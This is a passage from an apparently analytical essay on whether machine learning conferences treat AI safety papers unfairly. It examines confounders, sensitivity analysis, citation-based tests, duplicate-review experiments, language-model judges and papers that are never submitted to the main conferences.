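Suppose that ICLR accepts 15% of papers from such newcomers and 30% of papers from everyone else, regardless of subject. If newcomers write 35% of safety papers and 20% of other papers, the acceptance rates will be 24.75% and 27%. Safety papers will be 2.25 points behind without any reviewer caring about their subject. The size of the false gap is easy to calculate:

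$$\text{false gap} = \text{difference in how common the trait is} \times \text{difference in acceptance it makes}.$$

In the example, that is 15% of 15 points.

### Affiliation and preprints

Tran and colleagues found that papers from top-ten universities scored 0.15 points higher with reviewers (p = 0.028). When they controlled for the last author's reputation, the effect fell to about 0.12 points (p = 0.072), so part of the advantage may come from famous researchers rather than their universities. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell accounted for most of the effect. They found no meaningful trend between a university's rank and its papers' scores.

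A newer and much larger study found a smaller advantage. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. They split the data in two and compared papers with the same scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one half and 1.6 points lower in the other. Similar gaps appeared often when they shuffled the institution labels at random within each year, so these data alone are weak evidence of a disadvantage. But they had registered a plan to repeat the analysis on ICLR 2026, where the gap was 2.8 points and shuffling produced one as large only about 3% of the time.

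The 2026 result is the best evidence that affiliation matters, but it is harder to interpret because scores were reset after that year's identity leak. Authors at top institutions may have written more persuasive replies, which could explain some of the 2.8 points.

Chen and colleagues found a hint of the opposite effect, which may be because the two studies define a prestigious paper differently. Ibrahim and colleagues count a paper as prestigious if at least one author is at a top institution, whereas Chen and colleagues average over all the authors. A paper with one author at Stanford and five at little-known universities could be prestigious in one study and not in the other. The effect also nearly vanished when Ibrahim and colleagues used the top 10 institutions instead of the top 25. An effect this sensitive to definitions is probably small, and a study of safety papers should try more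 than one measure of prestige.

The effect of affiliation also seems to depend on preprints. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the disadvantage for papers without a top-25 author was 3.4 points if a preprint was online before the decision and only 0.2 points if not. Tran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2020: papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell scored 0.67 points higher with reviewers if a preprint was online during review, while papers from outside the top ten scored a statistically insignificant 0.08 points higher. Tran and colleagues singled out those three universities after seeing them do well, so 0.67 is probably too high. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so neither study shows that revealing their names caused the difference.

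The well-known institutions behind safety papers are often companies, and the evidence that a company affiliation helps a paper get accepted is weak. In 2020, the 303 papers from Google and DeepMind did almost exactly as well as their scores predicted, and the 110 from Facebook did not differ significantly from the prediction. The 92 from Microsoft did worse than predicted, by the equivalent of half a point. Companies need their own category in the matching, because a paper written entirely at Google DeepMind has no author at a top-25 university and could otherwise be grouped with one from an obscure college.

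The direction of the bias depends on who writes safety papers:

| If, compared with other authors, safety authors more often... | Without matching, safety papers seem to be treated... |
|---|---|
| are inexperienced | worse than they are |
| work at prestigious universities | better than they are |
| work at well-known AI companies | about as they are, on the 2020 evidence |
| are well known and post preprints | better than they are |

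More than one row can apply at once, for instance when a student writes a paper with a famous supervisor. Impressions of the dedicated safety community don't help much in deciding which rows apply, because most papers that the public tracker classifies as safety papers come from outside that community.

Affiliation is unlikely to explain a large gap by itself. If 60% of borderline safety papers and 40% of other borderline papers had no top-25 author, and all of them had a preprint online, the 3.4-point disadvantage would produce a false gap of only 0.7 points among borderline papers. Experience could produce a larger false gap, as in the newcomer example. However, Ibrahim and colleagues studied only papers with borderline scores, so affiliation may have a larger effect on which papers reach that range.

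### What an omitted variable did at NIH

A comparison can control for many variables and still miss one that matters. NIH has funded Black scientists less often than white scientists for many years. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (Taffe and Gilpin, 2021) describes an analysis of new applications from 2000 to 2006. NIH funded 17.1% of the applications led by Black scientists and 29.3% of those led by white scientists. NIH researchers later asked whether applicants' choice of research topic could explain part of the difference.

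*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm to sort 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 into 150 topics. Award rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic about ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one about smell. Eight topics contained 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists, and six of them had award rates significantly below average.

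Hoppe and colleagues' regression controlled for factors including the applicant's career stage, past applications and awards, the influence of earlier papers, and the type, region and funding of the applicant's institution. Among applications that reached discussion by a review panel, adding topic to the model reduced the estimated disadvantage of Black applicants from 3.2 percentage points to 2.5, a reduction of about a fifth. The researchers concluded that reviewers seemed to prefer some topics to others. Applications on the same topic went to many different panels, so a single harsh panel could not explain a topic's low award rate.

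Hoppe and colleagues didn't account for which NIH institute would fund each application. Institutes that received many applications on the topics Black scientists favoured tended to fund a smaller share of their applications. Hoppe and colleagues had checked that NIH funded Black and white applicants with similar scores at similar rates, but they pooled the institutes, so the check couldn't reveal differences between institutes.

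*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* re-examined the question with 96,697 first-time applications. Its first author, Michael Lauer, had also worked on the original study. Half of the applications from Black scientists fell into 15 topics. Reviewers treated applications on those topics much like the rest. Panels discussed 47.2% of them and 45.8% of the others, and the median scores were 40 and 39, where lower is better. Yet NIH funded 8.2% of the applications on those topics and 8.8% of the others. In a regression, the coefficient for these topics was −0.044. When the model also included the institute's award rate, the coefficient shrank to −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.

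For these topics, the lower chance of funding was mostly due to the institutes' award rates, not the reviewers' taste. The institute is a mediator and not a confounder, since the topic helps determine where an application goes. Applicants who chose these topics therefore did have a lower chance of funding, but leaving the institute out of the analysis led to the wrong explanation and the wrong remedy. Recruiting different reviewers would do little about an institute that can afford to fund few of its applications.

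The re-analysis doesn't show that NIH reviewers are indifferent to topic in general. It tested only one group of 15 topics, and the institutes' award rates explain only about two fifths of the variation in award rates across all the topics (a correlation of 0.62). Some of the remaining variation is luck, but some could come from reviewers preferring certain topics.

The primary area is the closest thing a conference has to an institute. An analyst who finds that safety papers are accepted less often should check whether the same is true of privacy and fairness papers in the same area. If it is, the area's standards are a more likely cause than hostility to safety, although safety authors would be just as disadvantaged.

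### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No analyst can measure everything, but it is possible to calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version for matched pairs. It uses only the pairs in which the conference accepted one paper and rejected the other. If subject made no difference and the matching were perfect, the rejected paper would be the safety paper half the time. Rosenbaum's method supposes that hidden differences can push those odds from 1:1 to as much as $\Gamma$:1, so that the chance rises to

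$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

The analyst increases $\Gamma$ until the result is no longer statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues' result is very sensitive to hidden differences between the matched papers. Their split of 218 pairs to 178 gave a p-value of 0.050 assuming no hidden differences, but with $\Gamma = 1.1$, the p-value could be as high as about 0.3. A slight unmeasured advantage for the papers from lower-ranked institutions would be enough to explain the hint of a penalty for prestige.

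An invented study of 1,500 safety papers with one partner each would hold up better. Suppose the conference accepts 24% of the safety papers and 30% of the partners, and the outcomes are as follows:

| Invented data | Partner accepted | Partner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety paper accepted | 120 | 240 |
| Safety paper rejected | 330 | 810 |

If there are no hidden differences, the p-value is about 0.0002. The result stays significant until $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.16, and hidden differences could account for the entire gap at $\Gamma = 330/240$, or about 1.38.

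To see what these numbers mean, imagine a trait that one paper in each pair has and the other lacks. If the trait multiplies the odds that a paper is about safety by $\Lambda$ and the odds of rejection by $\Delta$, then

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}.$$

A trait that multiplied both odds by 1.75 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, and one that multiplied both by about 2.3 could explain all of it. This is a worst case, because in many real pairs, both papers would have the trait or neither would.

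The formula for a false gap gives a less pessimistic answer. Inexperience produced a gap of 2.25 points in the newcomer example, and a hidden trait would have to produce one nearly three times as large to explain the 6 points in the invented study. If the trait cut acceptance from 30% to 15%, as inexperience did, it would have to be 40 percentage points more common among safety papers than among the papers they were matched with. It is hard to think of a fact about authors or formatting that would differ that much after matching.

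A difference in scientific quality could explain the gap much more easily, because quality has a large effect on acceptance. If a conference accepts half of strong papers and a tenth of weak ones, a 6-point gap would arise if 40% of the safety papers were strong, compared with 55% of the papers matched with them. Two groups could differ that much in quality and still look the same in length, authors, institutions and type of study.

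## Measuring paper quality without relying on the reviews

Researchers can't use reviewer scores to estimate the equal-quality gap, because the suspected bias may have affected the scores. A good substitute would not depend on the conference's decision and would mean the same thing for safety papers as for papers on other subjects. No substitute that researchers have tried meets both conditions.

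### Citations

Citations are the usual measure, because they come from the wider research community and accumulate for years after review. Tran and colleagues divided each ICLR 2020 paper's citations by the number of days it had been online, then compared how papers ranked by citation rate and by average reviewer score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.46 across all submissions. It was lower within each group of papers: 0.17 for those accepted as posters, 0.22 for those rejected or withdrawn, and about zero for the 155 chosen for talks or spotlights.

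Tran and colleagues attribute most of the 0.46 correlation to publicity, since high-scoring papers get into the conference and people then read and cite them. Publicity is probably part of the explanation, but splitting papers by decision would weaken the correlation even if publicity had no effect, because the papers within each group have similar scores.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, found much the same thing when they looked up their conference's papers seven years later. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* reports a correlation of 0.05 between review scores and citations for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising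 weak papers than strong ones.

Citations contain information that review scores lack. But if a conference wrongly rejects safety papers, those papers lose readers and therefore citations, and the low counts will later seem to justify the rejections. Comparing only papers with the same decision reduces this problem.

Raw citation counts probably overstate the quality of safety papers, because the field has grown quickly. Papers mostly cite earlier work on their own topic, so a paper on a growing topic has more later papers that might cite it. According to Xu and colleagues, ICLR submissions on test-time scaling (giving a model more computation when it answers) rose from 34 to 323 between 2025 and 2026, while those on transfer learning fell from 92 to 76. Suppose that each 2026 paper cited ten of the 2025 papers on its own topic. The average test-time scaling paper would receive 95 citations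 and the average transfer learning paper about 8, even if the papers were equally good.

The standard correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field. This works for comparisons within a field, but it makes every field's average equal to 1, so it removes any real difference in quality between safety and other subjects along with the inflation. It is better to compare safety papers with papers on topics that grew about as fast. Even then, citations would miss some of what safety research aims to achieve because, as Cortes and Lawrence note, they don't capture adoption in industry or public policy.

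### The outcome test

Researchers can also use citations to look for a double standard without comparing the quality of all submissions. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, called the outcome test, for cases like bank lending. If a bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Similarly, if safety papers face a higher bar, those that barely get in should be cited more than other papers that barely get in.

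Smart and Waldfogel (1996), in *A Citation-Based Test for Discrimination at Economics and Finance Journals*, used this approach to look for several kinds of bias, including bias between theoretical and empirical articles. They compared articles that editors had treated alike, as measured by length and position in the issue. If one group's articles were cited more than the others, they inferred that editors had undervalued that group. To their surprise, they found a bias in favour of authors outside top institutions.

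The test is only reliable for papers near the acceptance bar, because averages over all accepted papers depend on how many outstanding papers each group has. This problem is known as inframarginality. The table shows two imaginary conferences that each receive 100 safety papers and 100 others and accept 40 of each. The example assumes that citations measure quality perfectly.

| Invented data | Barely accepted | Clearly accepted | Average citations |
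|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar: safety | 10 papers with 20 citations | 30 papers with 60 | 50 |
| Same bar: other | 30 papers with 20 citations | 10 papers with 60 | 30 |
| Higher bar for safety: safety | 30 papers with 30 citations | 10 papers with 60 | 37.5 |
| Higher bar for safety: other | 10 papers with 20 citations | 30 papers with 60 | 50 |

At the first conference, safety papers and other papers face the same bar, but the accepted safety papers average 20 more citations. At the second, a safety paper must be good enough to earn 30 citations to get in and any other paper only 20, yet the accepted safety papers average fewer citations. Comparing averages would therefore wrongly suggest that safety papers face a higher bar at the first conference and a lower bar at the second.

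Averages can still be informative when combined with acceptance rates. Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that if a group has both a lower acceptance rate and better average outcomes among those accepted, it faced a higher bar. For safety papers, the proof's main assumption is that the share of submissions about safety either only rises or only falls as apparent quality rises. They expect this to be roughly true when decision makers find both groups about equally hard to judge.

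Their test would correctly find no discrimination at the first conference, where the acceptance rates are equal. It would also find none at the second, so it can miss a real double standard. It can also wrongly find discrimination if safety research produces more weak papers and more outstanding ones. Suppose a conference that holds all papers to the same standard accepts 30 of 100 safety papers, 25 of them with 60 citations and 5 with 20. The other papers are like those in the second row of the table. Safety papers then have a lower acceptance rate (30% against 40%), but the accepted ones have more citations on average (53 against 30).

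Looking directly at the barely accepted papers avoids this, but there are few of them. If ICLR received 1,500 safety papers and accepted 27%, the lowest-scoring fifth of those accepted would be about 80 papers. A few highly cited papers can dominate the average of such a small group. Because growth inflates safety citations, the test could also indicate a higher bar where none exists. No published study appears to have applied this test to safety papers.

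### A second committee

Another way to check a committee's judgement is to have a second committee review the same papers. NeurIPS has done this twice, each time with about a tenth of its submissions. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers at random into two groups and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 version. The organisers assigned each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided the reviewers at random between two copies of the paper. The committees didn't know about the duplication, but the authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

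| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Repeating the review would therefore have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Many of the disagreements were over close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's in 7%. The committees agreed even less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers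 were on both lists.

ICLR is probably about as inconsistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used nine years of public ICLR scores to simulate second committees and estimated that they would disagree with the first on 20% to 25% of papers. The method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, so the true rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher.

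Some people might take this much disagreement as a sign that reviewers treat unpopular subjects unfairly. But the experiments can't detect a bias that both committees share. Suppose a paper has quality $q$, reviewers in general take off a penalty $b$ for its subject, and each committee adds its own random error, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The difference between the two committees' scores is

$$(q - b + e_1) - (q - b + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

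The penalty cancels out, however large it is. Two committees that rejected every safety paper would agree perfectly about safety papers. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that committees that chose papers by their number of references would be consistent but wrong. They add that some inconsistency may be desirable, because it can keep a conference from always rejecting a particular type of paper.

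Noise in reviewing limits how much a safety author should infer from a rejection. When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other accepted it about 15% of the time. The rejection of one good safety paper is therefore very little evidence of bias. Ten researchers who each report such a rejection don't provide much evidence either, because people with rejected papers are more likely to complain.

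A second committee would be more informative if its members came from a different pool, such as safety researchers. If the general committee consistently scored safety papers lower than the specialists did, the two committees would differ in their standards, not just by chance. But the specialists might overvalue their own subject, so we couldn't tell from the comparison which committee was right.

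### A language model as judge

A language model isn't a member of either community, which makes it tempting as a neutral judge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions and choose the better paper in each. They combined the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

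They then accepted the papers with the highest strengths, up to the number that the conference had accepted. The results differed greatly by subject:

| ICLR 2024 area | Accepted by the model | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics, autonomy, planning | 56% | 32% |
| Societal considerations | 51% | 30% |
| Optimization | 12% | 31% |
| Learning theory | 12% | 50% |

If the model judged quality well, the second row would suggest that ICLR had undervalued the area that includes safety by about 21 points, and the same reasoning would imply that it had overvalued learning theory by 38 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may rate practical work more highly because its training data contain so much of it, or may be poor at following difficult mathematics. Either would explain the whole pattern without any bias among the reviewers.

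The two results are also connected, because the model had to accept a fixed number of papers. By the paper counts given earlier, its low ratings of learning theory and optimization papers freed about 140 places, and the extra societal and robotics papers filled about 155. The model might have accepted more societal papers only because it had places to fill, not because it rated them unusually highly.

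In the model's favour, its choices received as many citations as the reviewers' choices, averaging 20.0 against 19.4 (random choices would have averaged 8.6). When Zhang and colleagues forced the model to accept the same number of papers from each area as the reviewers had, its average fell to 19.0. So being free to favour some areas added about one citation per paper, which could just mean that papers in those areas cite more work. Citations don't help much to decide whether the model or the reviewers had the better balance of areas, because they aren't comparable between areas either.

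After accounting for chance, the model also agreed with human decisions less than the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed with each other. It accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, which Zhang and colleagues call roughly on par with the agreement between the committees. But choosing papers at random would have given 31% at ICLR and only 23% at NeurIPS, so the model was 10 points better than chance, while the second NeurIPS committee was more than 25 points better.

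GPT-4o mini is old and small, but newer models have similar problems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of ICLR 2026 papers with reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude. The models' scores correlated at 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other. Models seem to share many biases, so averaging several models' scores is unlikely to remove them. Having a language model rewrite a paper, without improving the science, raised its scores by 0.45 points on average. If safety authors write in a style that models score highly, their papers will look better than they are.

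A model could be more useful for comparing safety papers with each other. If it ranked the rejected safety papers above the accepted ones, a general bias toward applied work couldn't explain the result. But that result would only be about which safety papers get accepted, while the complaint is that safety papers as a group are accepted less often.

### Authors' rankings and later acceptance

ICML asks authors to rank their own submissions, and these rankings are another possible measure of quality. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), 1,342 authors with several submissions ranked their own papers, 2,592 in total. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that, among papers with similar review scores, those their authors had ranked higher later received more citations.

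An analyst could take authors who submitted both a safety paper and another paper, and check whether reviewers tended to score the safety paper lower than the author's ranking of their own papers implied. This holds the author fixed, which matching on measured features cannot fully do. But the rankings are subjective. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time. A researcher may also rank the safety paper first because they care more about safety.

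Another possible check is to track what happens to rejected papers. If a conference rejects good safety papers, other venues should accept a larger share of its rejected safety papers than of its other rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, about a third, later appeared at other venues, including 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* followed 24,900 papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn from it. It found that 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or at an indexed venue, and that ICLR accepted 280 of the 24,900 in a later year. Neither study gives separate figures for safety papers.

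Such figures would also be hard to interpret. The next conference often has many of the same reviewers, so a bias they share would count against safety papers there too. Authors revise papers between submissions, and a paper accepted on the second try may have deserved rejection on the first. If safety authors are quicker to give up and publish a blog post instead, their papers will seem weaker than they are.

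*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists a paper by Qi and colleagues that won a best paper award at ICLR 2025 after NeurIPS had rejected it in 2024. The rejected paper's senior author said its key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions. It is about why the safety training of language models is easy to undo, so it would count as a safety paper under almost any definition. But the same list includes a paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model from a large one, which NeurIPS rejected in 2014, so conferences also make this kind of mistake with papers that aren't about safety. The ICLR award also shows that a safety paper can win one of the field's highest honours.

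### Whether weaker evidence justifies lower scores

Even with a perfect measure of quality, people could disagree about whether reviewers had been unfair, because reviewers have to judge a paper by the evidence it presents. Some safety claims are hard to check. A paper that presents a defence against jailbreaks implies that attacks will fail, including attacks nobody has tried yet. A paper about deception by future systems has to rely on experiments on present ones. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions asked reviewers whether claims were "well-supported by theoretical analysis or experimental results", so a reviewer who marks down a paper for lacking that support is following the instructions.

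There is also a statistical reason why papers that are hard to judge might get lower scores. A sensible reviewer who doesn't trust their impression of a paper should move their estimate towards the average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{impression} - \text{average}).$$

Suppose the average paper deserves a score of 5, the bar for acceptance is 6, and a reviewer's impression of a paper is 7. The less reliable the reviewer's impressions are, the closer the estimate of the paper's quality should be to the average. With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 6.6 and the paper is accepted. With a reliability of 0.4, it is 5.8 and the paper is rejected. Conferences accept only about a quarter of submissions, so the bar is above the average, and moving estimates toward the average mostly hurts good papers. If reviewers judged safety papers less reliably, good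 safety papers would be accepted less often than equally good papers on other subjects. That gap would be real, but it would be wrong to call it bias, because it wouldn't come from reviewers disliking safety.

The first reply is that this applies to only some safety papers. Most accepted safety papers are about interpretability, training methods or attacks, and many of these report ordinary experiments. If a paper claims that an attack works on five models, a reviewer can check that as easily as any other benchmark result. The paper claims only to have found a flaw, so reviewers have no reason to mark it down because it is hard to prove that a system is safe.

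Another reply is that other machine learning papers extrapolate too. People who propose a new architecture often test it on small models and suggest that the results will hold for large ones. Lower scores for safety papers are justified only if reviewers are equally strict about extrapolation in other papers.

Finally, a safety paper's claims may be hard to assess because the reviewers don't know the literature. Their caution is then reasonable, but the conference's choice of reviewers has put the authors at a disadvantage. Whether the difficulty comes from the paper or the reviewers is the most important point to settle, because it determines whether the remedy is stronger papers or better matching of reviewers to papers.

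Public scores can help distinguish reviewers' caution from dislike of the subject. Caution should pull safety papers' scores towards the middle, so that weak safety papers score higher than equally weak papers on other subjects. Dislike should lower the scores of strong and weak safety papers alike. A conference could also test whether the difficulty lies with the reviewers by sending safety papers to two committees of specialists and checking whether they agree with each other more than two ordinary committees do. If they do, the evidence in the papers is probably easier to judge than it seemed, unless the specialists agree only because they share tastes.

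## Papers that are never submitted to the main conference

An acceptance rate covers only submitted papers. Safety researchers can instead send their work to a workshop or journal, post it as a preprint or on a forum, or publish it as a company report. If they hold back a different kind of paper than other researchers do, the raw gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers will be misleading, even if an analyst labels every submission correctly.

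### Errors in both directions

Safety papers can have a lower acceptance rate even when reviewers treat them like other papers, if researchers don't submit some of the strongest ones. Suppose a conference accepts 60% of strong papers and 15% of weak ones, whatever their subject. Of the papers on other subjects, 40% are strong, so the conference accepts 33% of them. Safety researchers write 200 papers with the same mix, 80 strong and 120 weak, but they release 50 of the strong ones as company reports instead of submitting them. The conference accepts 36 of the remaining 150, or 24%, which is nine points lower than the rate for other papers.

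Suppose another conference really is biased. Half of the 200 safety papers resemble ordinary machine learning, and the conference accepts 33% of those submitted, the same rate as for other subjects. The other half are just as good but use unfamiliar set-ups, and the conference accepts only 15% of those submitted. Authors know this, so they submit only 20 of the 100 unfamiliar papers. The conference then accepts 36 of 120 safety papers, or 30%, which is close to the 33% for other subjects. If all 200 had been submitted, it would have accepted 24%.

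| Invented data | If authors submitted everything | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, strong papers go elsewhere | 66 of 200 (33%), gap 0 | 36 of 150 (24%), gap −9 points |
| Bias, unfamiliar papers go elsewhere | 48 of 200 (24%), gap −9 points | 36 of 120 (30%), gap −3 points |

If authors submit a share $s$ of the safety papers they write, the acceptance rate for all of those papers would be

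$$s \times a_{\text{submitted}} + (1-s) \times a_{\text{missing}},$$

where $a_{\text{missing}}$ is the rate at which the conference would have accepted the rest. Nobody observes that rate, but it is possible to put limits on it. Suppose authors submit 80% of their safety papers and the conference accepts 27% of those. If it would have accepted between 10% and 50% of the missing papers, the rate for all safety papers lies between 23.6% and 31.6%. That range is wider than most of the gaps discussed so far.

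Authors in other fields also choose which papers to submit to the main conference. Vision researchers, for example, can submit to large conferences of their own. Self-selection distorts the comparison only to the extent that safety authors choose differently.

### Workshops

A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single topic, held alongside the main conference, with its own call for papers. The conference decides which topics get a workshop. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals this year, ICML (2026) accepted 44 of 247, and ICLR accepted 40 of 135, as many as it had rooms for. The ICML organisers acknowledge that some of their choices were subjective, "reflecting our personal taste as scientists".

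Safety topics have done reasonably well in this competition. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, lists 40 workshops, including one on alignment between people and AI, one on trust in language models and one on hallucination. The organisers of the 40 workshops expected about 3,685 papers in total, or roughly 92 per workshop.

The workshop on mechanistic interpretability is much bigger than that. Its organisers counted 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. In 2026 the venue had room for about 200 posters, a quarter of the submissions. The organisers accepted further papers as virtual posters if they were good enough, so the overall acceptance rate was presumably higher.

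Those 801 submissions can't all be counted as papers that the main conference lost. The organisers thought a noticeable share of them looked like low-effort AI-generated work. Workshops of this kind are also non-archival, so a paper presented there doesn't count as published and can still go to a main conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited papers already accepted at ICML and papers under review at NeurIPS, as well as unpublished work. Many authors therefore use the workshop to reach an extra audience or get early feedback.

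The rules also change from year to year. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed papers that were under review elsewhere but not papers that a conference had already accepted. The share of workshop papers that also appear at main conferences would probably be larger in 2026 than in 2024, even if authors' habits had stayed the same. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025 had a separate track for papers from the main conference and checked them only for relevance, so including that track would inflate the workshop's acceptance rate.

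### Position papers and TMLR

Some safety work can also go to position-paper tracks. ICML has had one since 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025 (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). The NeurIPS criteria look favourable to unpopular subjects, because the track welcomes controversial topics and reviewers mainly judge whether a paper presents a compelling position that deserves more exposure, regardless of whether they agree with it.

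But the NeurIPS track was very hard to get into. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports 657 submissions at closing. After withdrawals and desk rejections, 496 remained, and the track accepted 40 of them (NeurIPS, 2025). It therefore accepted about 8% of the papers considered, or 6% of all submissions, compared with 24.5% in the main track. The public records mentioned earlier include all 40 accepted papers but only 55 others, so they are missing about 400 of the rejected papers.

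Many people also thought that the position track was biased against technical topics in 2025. NeurIPS (2026) replies that some of the technical papers belonged elsewhere, but it plans to broaden the track's scope. A technical argument that some method of overseeing AI will fail could easily have suited neither track, with too few new results for the main track and too much mathematics for the position track. Decisions in 2025 came so late that some authors missed the deadline for resubmitting to another venue, so submitting to the position track could also keep a paper out of another conference's records.

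NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track grew to 969 submissions in 2026 and that a detector flagged AI-generated text in every part of 28.2% of them. NeurIPS said it would desk-reject 178 papers under its policy on AI use and request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. The track's acceptance rate for 2026 will depend heavily on whether analysts count these papers.

Nobody appears to have counted the position papers about safety at NeurIPS or ICML, so it is not known whether the position paper tracks accept safety papers that the main track would reject.

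Papers published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) can also be presented at conferences. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, its editors can certify a paper as suitable for a joint track at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. In August 2026, one of the certified papers was about detecting poisoned training data, which many definitions would count as safety research. If its authors present it at ICLR, the programme will include a safety paper that was never among the conference's submissions. A count of safety papers on the programme should leave such papers out before it is compared with the number submitted.

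### What researchers say

There appears to be no published survey of why safety researchers skip conferences, but several researchers have given reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts, which leaves less to gain from publishing there.

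In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) summarises a few conversations with safety researchers outside academia. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. He concluded that they lacked incentives, and suggested that funders require work that outsiders can read and use. Researchers at non-profits may not need accepted papers to get a job, as university researchers do.

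Some readers of the post defended not submitting. One argued that for some projects, writing for a conference would halve real progress, or reduce it further if it changed what people chose to work on. Another reader replied that people who avoid peer review can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that their work repeats something they hadn't read. Depending on which commenter is right, the papers missing from conferences may include some of the best safety work, as at the unbiased conference above, or many that would have been rejected on their merits.

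These people mainly cite speed, effort and audience, and none says that they stay away because reviewers dislike safety. Someone who doesn't know how to write a machine learning paper might be deterred by the expectation of rejection, but the cause would be the paper's form, not its subject. The closest thing to a complaint about topic comes from a reader who commented on the Transformer article. The reader claims that most scholars at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences, and that the rest do work which academics don't find interesting, but gives no figures.

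Companies also filter papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If they are right, some safety papers never reach a conference because of their subject. This would reduce the number of safety submissions but would not be evidence about reviewers.

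All these accounts come from people a journalist or a forum happened to reach, and most of them work outside universities. Most accepted safety papers come from researchers with no known link to dedicated safety organisations, and those researchers may well submit everything they write. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 forum post, estimates that about a third of ICML's best-paper awards that year went to work relevant to safety or alignment. It also estimates that the conferences contain two to three times as much relevant work on current AI methods as a reader would find by following the forums.

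### The subfields that barely appear

The public tracker found hardly any accepted papers on control, model organisms or AI welfare (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). This doesn't prove that conferences reject such work, because few papers may have been submitted. The nine accepted control papers could come from 90 submissions, a 10% acceptance rate that would suggest a serious problem, or from 30 submissions, a 30% rate that would be ordinary.

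There are good reasons to expect few submissions. Researchers only began to use "control" and "model organisms" in this sense around 2023, so there was little to submit for most of the tracker's eight years. Much of the work comes from companies and non-profits, where people have less need for conference papers. Research on AI welfare is often philosophical and may suit a philosophy journal better. The tracker also gives each paper only one subdomain, so some control papers may be listed under monitoring.

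Rejection, non-submission and novelty would all produce a short list of accepted papers, but they predict different things about papers that were not accepted:

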